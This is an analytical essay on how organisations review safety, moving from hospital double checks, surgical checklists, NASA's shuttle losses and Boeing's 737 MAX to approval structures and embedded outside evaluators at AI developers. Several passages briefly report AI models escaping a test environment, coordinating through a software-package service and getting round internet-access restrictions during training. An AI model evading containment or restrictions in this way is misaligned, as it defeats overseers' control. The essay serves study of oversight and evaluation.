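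The researchers compared what they had seen with the patients' records, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked identified the errors. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. For doses that required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed the check and 71 per 100 when they did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the result was compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

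The nurses usually did a second check, but it was almost never independent, which defeated the rule's purpose. Of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent double check, only 36 got one. Another 3,296 got a primed check, in which the first nurse told the second something about what she was checking. This can lead the second nurse to confirm the first nurse's mistake. The study included too few independent checks to determine whether they work. It does show that a detailed written policy produced almost none, even though double-checking took about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

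Double checks had better results when they were optional. The odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to ask a colleague to check, even though nearly all of these checks were primed too. The nurses may have asked when they were unsure, so the second nurse knew there was something to look for. They may also have double-checked when the ward was calmer, since they were less likely to do so while multitasking, and the adjustments may not have fully accounted for this.

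Other research also shows that two signatures can be weak evidence of a real check. The study of children's wards described the second check as "performative at best", something nurses did because the form required two signatures. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff who knew they were in a simulation carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Nurses skip checks partly for reasons that more training would not fix, such as the frequent interruptions, high workloads and lack of a second nurse listed in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

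A randomised trial published in 2026 compared independent double checks with single checks. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals carried out simulated drug rounds with planted errors. Nurses found 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when checking independently in pairs. If the two nurses in each pair had missed errors independently of each other, and each had been as careful as when working alone, the pairs would have missed only about 11% of the errors (0.337²) and found 89%. Adding a second nurse therefore produced about half the improvement expected from this simple calculation.

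The benefit was limited to experienced nurses, who found 82.5% of the errors in pairs and 63.2% alone. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs found 67% and single nurses 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These nurses did worse as the first of two checkers than alone, as Sagan's shirking hypothesis would predict. The nurses knew they were in a simulation, so the results may overstate how well both kinds of check work.

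Before this trial, the systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* had found insufficient evidence that double checks reduced errors or harm more than single checks did. Only three of the studies it reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Defenders of double checks replied in PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that both good-quality studies of effectiveness had found a benefit, and argued for using independent checks judiciously. The trial partly supports them. Hospitals would probably gain more from a few truly independent checks by experienced nurses than from a primed check of almost every dose.

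For an AI developer, an independent check would mean giving the second reviewer the raw results and asking for her conclusion before she sees the first reviewer's. If she receives a finished, signed report instead, its conclusion influences her check from the start.

### Why surgical checklists worked in some places and not others

Checklists also raise the question of what people do once a form is complete. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items that the operating team confirms together. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% after hospitals introduced it, according to *Surgical checklists*. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues made a similar comparison across hospitals in Ontario, Canada, and found that deaths fell by only 8.5%, which was not statistically significant, according to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist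 decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*.

Supporters of the checklist blame the way hospitals introduced it. Berry and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2017), wrote that introducing checklists across whole populations had produced uneven results, and that a checklist works only if surgical teams change their behaviour. Their group, which included Haynes, ran a twelve-part programme in South Carolina to change it. Hospitals joined voluntarily and set up a leadership team of clinicians and executives. On this view, Ontario tested the effect of requiring a checklist rather than of using one properly, as teams did in the 2009 study.

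Scotland's results give this some support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths fell by a relative 36.6% after Scotland introduced the checklist nationally, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. That comparison makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, and its other parts may have caused some of the improvement.

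Sceptics can point out that "they didn't use it properly" could explain away any failure. The title of a review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, is a fair summary of the evidence. To test the supporters' explanation, researchers would have to score each team's use of the checklist before knowing how its patients fared, then check whether teams with higher scores lose fewer patients. They would also have to allow for emergencies, in which teams may skip the checklist because the patient is already close to death.

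Both sides could agree that the number of completed forms is a poor measure of safety. Outsiders learn little about safety when a developer reports that every model went through its approval process, just as they learn little when a hospital reports a completed checklist for every operation.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In surgery and drug checks, the reviewers may fail to look. The space shuttle Challenger is a harder case, because engineers had looked many times at the fault that destroyed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had burned through it. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, had warned in a teleconference that the cold could affect the seals, but NASA's managers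 went ahead.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident blamed flawed decision-making. Its report gave the impression that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly taken a risk, broken internal rules, and withheld from their own superiors the engineers' objections.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first accepted this account. She was collecting cases of misconduct by organisations, and Challenger seemed to be a good example. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she changed her mind. She compared the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report with NASA's written procedures and discovered, in the thirteenth month of her research, that the managers had followed the rules in all three. She then went through the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using a public archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and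 transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

Vaughan found a cycle that repeated over the years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, such as an O-ring eroded by hot gas, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew. The next time, they compared any new damage with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design. They also tried repairs, such as a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has happened yet.

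Suppose reviewers accept any result that is no more than 10% worse than the last one they accepted. No single approval looks reckless, but after ten approvals they may be accepting damage 2.6 times as bad as at the start. A second signature would make little difference if both reviewers compare the new result with the same precedent, because that shared standard would cause both to miss the problem.

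Vaughan's explanation implies that harsher penalties won't deter managers who don't think they are doing anything wrong. In an earlier article, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she criticised the idea of the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the benefits of breaking a rule against the likely penalty. She cited a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. She accepted that such managers exist, and mentioned executives who knowingly fixed prices and the Ford memo that weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against the deaths a redesign would prevent. But she objected to assuming that calculation is the usual cause of misconduct.

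Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years before the accident than about the final night. Thiokol's engineers had worked within the same culture and approved earlier flights, yet they objected to this one, so the culture had not hidden the danger from everyone. The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for arguing that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, criticized Vaughan for using culture as the explanation instead of power. In his view, managers had the power to overrule the engineers and used it.

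One reply, suggested by Columbia Magazine's summary, is that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers that the launch was unsafe. But a launch review would normally require proof that a flight is safe, so critics can ask why the engineers had to prove the opposite. A manager who reverses the burden of proof can be held responsible for that decision. NASA's documents are good evidence about whether anyone broke a written rule, but weaker evidence about motives, because a manager who sincerely believed the seals were safe might have signed the same form as one who talked himself into believing it.

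### Does the same thing happen at AI developers?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to the companies building advanced AI. They argue that a company can complete its safety processes "in full compliance" and still cause a catastrophe, because the drift happens through those processes. They identify four mechanisms in Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019:

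- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to wait have to prove that there is a danger.
- **False assurance from prior success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps a warning in one part of an organisation from reaching the people who could act on it, without anyone deliberately hiding it.
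- **Erosion of independent oversight** occurs when a regulator comes to trust a company instead of checking its work. Boeing employees, for example, did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

The claim about full compliance is plausible but rests mostly on Challenger. By the paper's own account, operators at Three Mile Island had developed informal workarounds, and their practice had moved far from the written procedures. This is routine non-compliance, even if managers tolerated it. A company worried about that kind of drift should check whether people follow its rules, while a company worried about NASA's kind should check whether the rules still set the right standard.

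The paper's evidence about AI developers also varies in strength. The table shows which claims the paper documents and which it infers from older industries, and adds facts from the developers' disclosures.

| Mechanism | Evidence about AI developers | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Companies compete openly, and OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update despite testers' unease | That the burden of proof has generally shifted as it did at NASA; the paper relies largely on theoretical work about AI races |
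| False assurance | Models have passed tests that were not designed to detect their worst behaviour | That each uneventful release lowers the standard for the next |
| Structural secrecy | Former employees have said publicly that safety came second to products; at OpenAI, signs seen in May and June did not reach the people leading the July response | That this is the normal state of these companies |
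| Erosion of oversight | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies | That oversight has eroded as it did in aviation, since AI never had a strong regulator to begin with |

The evidence for structural secrecy is the strongest in the table, and OpenAI's record supports it better than the resignations do. People who leave in protest are a selected group, since satisfied staff have less reason to write about their experience. The OpenAI disclosures include dates, findings and decisions that an investigator could check. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident to show that dangerous behaviour by models is no longer hypothetical, but an escape from a test environment doesn't by itself show that staff had gradually lowered their standards.

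The paper says that conditions at AI developers are consistent with the normalisation of deviance but that "consistency is not proof", and it describes its main contribution as conceptual. The same facts could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. All three historical cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often companies with the same four mechanisms avoid one. The paper also acknowledges that people in AI safety know far more about such risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but argues that awareness isn't enough if the organisation stays the same.

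To distinguish learning from drift, Barkett and colleagues propose studying how developers revise their safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information. If its standards are drifting, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and grow more permissive. This is a useful test, but a new model often both shows what AI can now do and puts pressure on competitors. Anthropic's new threshold for biological weapons, for example, could reflect either learning or drift. Researchers would need to study many revisions, and whoever judges whether a revision is more permissive shouldn't know what a competitor did that month.

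The paper's recommendations for sign-offs draw on the Challenger disaster. A company should treat an earlier successful release as a precedent, not as proof of safety, and require fresh evidence for each more capable model. When it releases a model in stages, it should move to the next stage only if there is evidence of safety, rather than continuing unless there is evidence of danger. Staff should document objections formally, and managers should answer them in writing. The people who can halt a release should be independent of those who want to ship it, and that independence depends on how the company is organised.

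A developer could look for drift without waiting years for policy revisions to accumulate. It could take old evaluation reports that reviewers sent back, disguise the models and dates, and mix them with current reports. If today's reviewers approve reports that their predecessors rejected, the standard has changed. That could be justified if the company has since learned that the old concern was mistaken, but the reviewers should be able to cite the evidence. If they can cite only that earlier models caused no harm, they are making the same inference that NASA made about its O-rings.

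## How does organisational structure affect evaluators?

An evaluator may run a test well and still report the result too late, too mildly, or to someone with no power to act on it. Whether this happens depends partly on her position relative to the people who want the model released. Most discussions of that position are about whether she is "independent". Independence has several parts, and an organisation can change one without changing the others.

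| Part of the structure | How it can distort a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the evaluator | She may soften a finding to win the next contract |
| Whom she reports to | Her manager may also be responsible for the launch, and may pass on a milder version |
| Who can stop a run or release | A clear warning changes nothing if the people who receive it have no authority |
| Who sets the deadline | She may shorten the test or skip a check |
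| Who sees the raw results | If only she does, nobody can find an error or omission in her summary |

An evaluator employed by a developer can be freer to deliver bad news than a formally independent firm. This is the case if the employee reports to the board, has a secure job and can halt a launch, while the developer hires the firm for each release, sets its deadline and edits its report. Irregular was a separate company from the developers whose models it tested, but its chief executive still blamed time pressure for its error.

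### A trial with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence that these arrangements change what evaluators report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required many plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a breach could expect to lose the client.

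The economists and the regulator ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. They left about half under the old system and made several changes for the rest:

- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, about one in five. The researchers called these repeats back-checks.
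- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

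Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the same auditor reported more honestly at one plant than at another, depending on who had chosen and paid her. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain that difference.

A simplified calculation shows why the changes might work. Let *d* be the chance that an honest report loses the auditor a client, *V* the value of that client's future business, *b* the chance that a back-check exposes a false report, and *L* what she loses if it does. A purely self-interested auditor will lie when

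d × V > b × L.

If a client is worth $100,000 to an evaluator and honesty gives her a 50% chance of losing it, she gains $50,000 on average by lying. Without back-checks, nothing offsets that gain. If a back-check would expose one false report in five, the penalty has to exceed $250,000 to deter her. Random assignment and central payment remove the gain from lying, so even a small penalty is enough. The trial introduced all the changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed.

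The Gujarat result doesn't transfer easily to AI. A technician can put a second probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but two honest evaluators may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can test an advanced model. Gujarat had a regulator to assign the auditors and act on their reports. The trial also addressed deliberate misreporting. Its reforms would not have closed the network connection that Irregular left open by mistake, although a fee that doesn't depend on speed might have allowed more time to check it.

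Back-checks are the easiest part to copy. A developer or a government institute could pick one evaluation in five at random, give the raw results and the model to a second team, and publish how often the teams disagreed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes other safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers, and standard terms would prevent a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Many of the contributors work for organisations that would gain from a larger market for audits, but stricter rules on independence would also constrain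 those organisations.

### Columbia and the case for a separate technical authority

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who came from outside the plants, most safety reviewers work inside the organisation they review. For them, who they report to and who has the authority to stop the work matter more than who hired them. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is the classic example.

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, much as it had accepted damaged seals before the Challenger accident.

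The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive technical requirements. The safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding. NASA's leaders had set a date in February 2004 for delivering a section of the International Space Station, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Treating the foam as a serious danger would have put that date at risk.

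The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power over anomalies mattered because Columbia's engineers could not stop anything while managers classified foam strikes as routine.

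NASA later gave its technical and safety specialists a line of authority separate from its programmes. The shuttle then made 22 more flights without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had about a two in three chance of completing another 22 safely. A separate authority can also miss the same problems as the programme, since its members may have trained with the programme's staff and accepted the same damage on earlier flights.

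### The 737 MAX: one pilot or a system of delegation?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. The pilots on the first flight had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

The individual explanation centres on Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, who dealt with the group at the aviation regulator, the FAA, that decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing's engineers had designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds. When Forkner came across the extended version in a simulator in 2016, he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors accused him of concealing the change after that so that airlines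 could avoid expensive training. His lawyers replied that the engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

Boeing had already settled its own case in January 2021. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. The agreement stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Boeing therefore paid as a company for misconduct that the agreement attributed largely to individuals. After prosecutors accused Boeing of breaching the agreement, the two sides reached another settlement in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge.

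The structural explanation starts with the FAA's decision to delegate much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, whom Boeing selected and managed. According to the 2020 report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid simulator training for pilots, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, even though the airliner's version differed in important ways.

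We can compare the explanations by asking what would have happened if one thing had been different. If Forkner had told the FAA everything he knew, the agency might have required better training, and the crews might have recognised the fault in time. But the software, which he did not design, would still have relied on one sensor. If engineers with no stake in the delivery date had assessed the extended MCAS, they might have demanded a second sensor, which could have prevented both crashes whatever the manual contained. The structural explanation accounts for more of the danger than the individual one, which mainly concerns whether pilots were prepared for it.

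Forkner's acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove fraud. He may still have made a difference, so the acquittal doesn't settle this comparison. Nor can anyone test whether another pilot in his job, under the same commercial promise, would have spoken up. The Gujarat experiment comes closest to such a test, and there the structure changed what the same people reported.

There is also a good argument for delegation, since a regulator can't employ enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, and manufacturers know their own designs best. In the almost ten years before the first crash, the FAA was delegating heavily and accidents killed hardly any passengers on American airlines. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, and manufacturers still employ the evaluators. But the FAA must now approve the people manufacturers select, and the law prohibits interference with them,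 which lets them speak more freely.

### Can organisation make a complex system safe?

Charles Perrow thought that no reform of this kind would be enough for some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, each event follows quickly from the last, leaving little room to stop or improvise. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a disaster, no matter how good the staff are.

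Charles Perrow believed that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled make contradictory demands on an organisation. Tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures, because there is no time to debate, but complexity requires that people on the spot be free to work out what is happening. Adding safeguards doesn't solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact.

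In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. On a carrier, officers run routine operations through a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency, authority moves to whoever knows most. Even a junior sailor can halt a landing if the deck isn't clear. Kroll and colleagues write that such organisations also commonly treat small irregularities as problems, reward maintenance as well as novelty, and spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who decides.

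Perrow's supporters reply that the Berkeley group chose organisations because of their good records and can't show that the same habits would work elsewhere. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. Behind an apparently excellent record, he found many dangerous near-accidents that officials had reasons to hide. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained more.

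The dispute is difficult to settle because each side can explain away contrary evidence. Perrow's supporters can say a dangerous system that has run safely for thirty years hasn't had its accident yet, and if an admired organisation has a disaster, its defenders can say it had stopped being highly reliable. The theories are also less opposed than they seem. High-reliability researchers did not promise perfect safety, and Perrow thought most accidents were caused by ordinary mismanagement rather than unavoidable complexity.

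In Perrow's terms, the Hugging Face incident was complex but not tightly coupled. Nobody at OpenAI expected a service that supplied software packages to become a message board for agents, but staff had about six weeks between the first sign and the break-in. That is plenty of time to stop a test, so an organisation could have prevented the incident. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and call for stronger incentives and accountability. This may not be true of future systems. If agents can do in minutes what took these agents days, staff will not have time to intervene, and a structure that relies on someone raising the alarm and waiting for a manager will be too slow.

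### Who approves models at AI developers?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive decides. He is also responsible for revenue and launch dates, so he has to balance safety against schedule, as the space shuttle's managers did. The main check on his decisions is the board's Safety and Security Committee. In a memorandum signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, OpenAI recognised the committee's power to require safety measures, up to halting a release.

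How freely the committee can use that power depends partly on who sits on the board. OpenAI's charitable foundation controls a for-profit company, and each has its own board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who has chaired the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding another foundation-only director. The critics see a conflict between the foundation's mission and investors' returns. Directors who sit on both boards can ask better questions because they know the company's plans, but they also have a duty to the business, which would be hurt by a halted launch.

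Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the company's policy and carries it out. This makes one person clearly responsible for safety, which high-reliability researchers would favour. But an officer who decides whether a late analysis broke the policy is also judging their own work. The separate channel for staff to raise concerns only partly solves this.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives the examples of an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google, DeepMind's parent company. When a model reaches an ability level that the framework treats as critical, it should be generally released only after the appropriate body has judged the safety case adequate. An executive would find it harder to pressure a committee than a single officer. However, the framework does not specify which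 body decides in a given case, so it could be difficult to establish who was answerable for an error.

All three companies keep the power to stop a release inside the organisation. That alone doesn't make their arrangements weak, since the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA's technical authority to be internal too. But the board insisted that the authority have its own money and no responsibility for the schedule. The companies have published much more about who reviews and approves than about who sets the reviewers' budgets and deadlines. A company could follow the board's advice by having its directors fund the evaluation team and letting only that team's head waive a failed test.

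### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Outsiders had previously done most of their testing shortly before a release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, for example, describes how the company has supported independent evaluations of early model versions before deployment, starting with GPT-4.

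Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished product is too late. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the procedures and monitors around the model, which outsiders can't see by testing the finished product. Apollo, itself an evaluator, points to the Hugging Face incident, which arose long before any final version existed. The incident is a good reason to give evaluators earlier access, but access would not have been enough in that case, because OpenAI's own employees saw the agents misbehave in May and June and the work continued.

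Anthropic has gone further towards what it proposed. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

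METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval and get more information than those in the lowest tier, who do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is in the lowest tier.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not how it was appointed. A regulator chooses a bank's inspectors, and the bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can decline to renew the arrangement. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict. But an organisation that studies advanced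 models needs access to them, and fear of losing that access could affect a report just as fear of losing a fee could.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms that OpenAI and its evaluators have published, many of which thezvi collects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Time and limits |
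|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; approved staff only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
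| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

The evaluators did win some useful protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only after it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which its staff will work on site.

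Critics object that this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' announcements support the article's main points about access.

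OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Its caution is partly justified, since unpublished models and training methods are very valuable to competitors and attackers, and a company may let in more evaluators if each sees only part of the system. But Anthropic has similar secrets and accepted broader access, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain OpenAI's limits on access.

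The choice of what to examine may matter more than the number of laptops. All four projects mainly examine models, training and tests, and thezvi notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator working under these terms might discover that a monitor misses certain behaviour, but would have no mandate to ask why the staff on call let a run continue, or what evidence a manager relied on to restart it.

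Goodfire's position also shows that an evaluator needs more than access to be independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such advice can make models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit.

### Can employees speak freely to evaluators?

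An evaluator who interviews staff depends on their willingness to answer. Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had stayed within their jobs' mandates, and that the investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was writing its rules for working with outsiders during the investigation. Wang said that an executive had given her access to the executive's email for recruitment, that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked, and that when she opened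 a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has given only a general reason and has not published the details of the accusations disputed in the letter. Dismissal could be reasonable if the researchers knowingly broke a clear rule, but if the rules were still changing, OpenAI punished them for a gap in its own procedures. Either way, employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably tell evaluators less. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and doing so would help whether or not the dismissals were fair.

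In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) makes the wider point that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Embedded evaluators could change this, but not if the company controls both which employees they meet and which of those employees' statements they publish.

### Is the problem OpenAI's culture?

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He resigned and published an essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that releasing systems, finding problems and then adding safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted developers to operate more like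 nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slower planning.

Robinson thought new rules would not be enough, because the approach came from extreme confidence that the company could solve problems as they arose. One of his examples was a later incident in which a model in training got round restrictions on its internet access. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that the monitoring system, which should have shut the model off automatically, only alerted staff.

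OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied in a statement relayed by Voice of Sikkim that the company tries to keep its models' abilities within what it can handle safely, and that it slows down when necessary by pausing training or delaying a model. He also mentioned stronger security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. His reply described particular measures, but Robinson's complaint was about the attitude behind the company's judgment of when such measures are needed.

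Robinson's years inside the approval process make him a valuable witness, but "a broken culture" can fit almost any event. For example, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra days before his essay appeared, after the model did badly in alignment tests. A defender could say that the process worked, and a critic that the company acted only because the public was watching. A more testable claim would be that staff had less time for safety work before each launch than before the previous one, or that managers released models while reviewers' serious questions remained unanswered. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", and OpenAI's internal calendars could show whether reviewers' time shrank.

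Even if Robinson is right about the cause, OpenAI may not be able to fix it by adopting a better culture. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating a safety culture as something to install, like an operating system. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for thinking of culture this way. They argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power, and that it affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. A company can, for example, teach its staff to speak up and still promote the managers who ignore them.

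The same applies to appointing an official critic. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the group saw it as a formality. A critic also needs independence, relevant information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Robinson evidently had information and a senior role, but *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware) reports that he thought the pace made it nearly impossible to change the company's thinking from inside.

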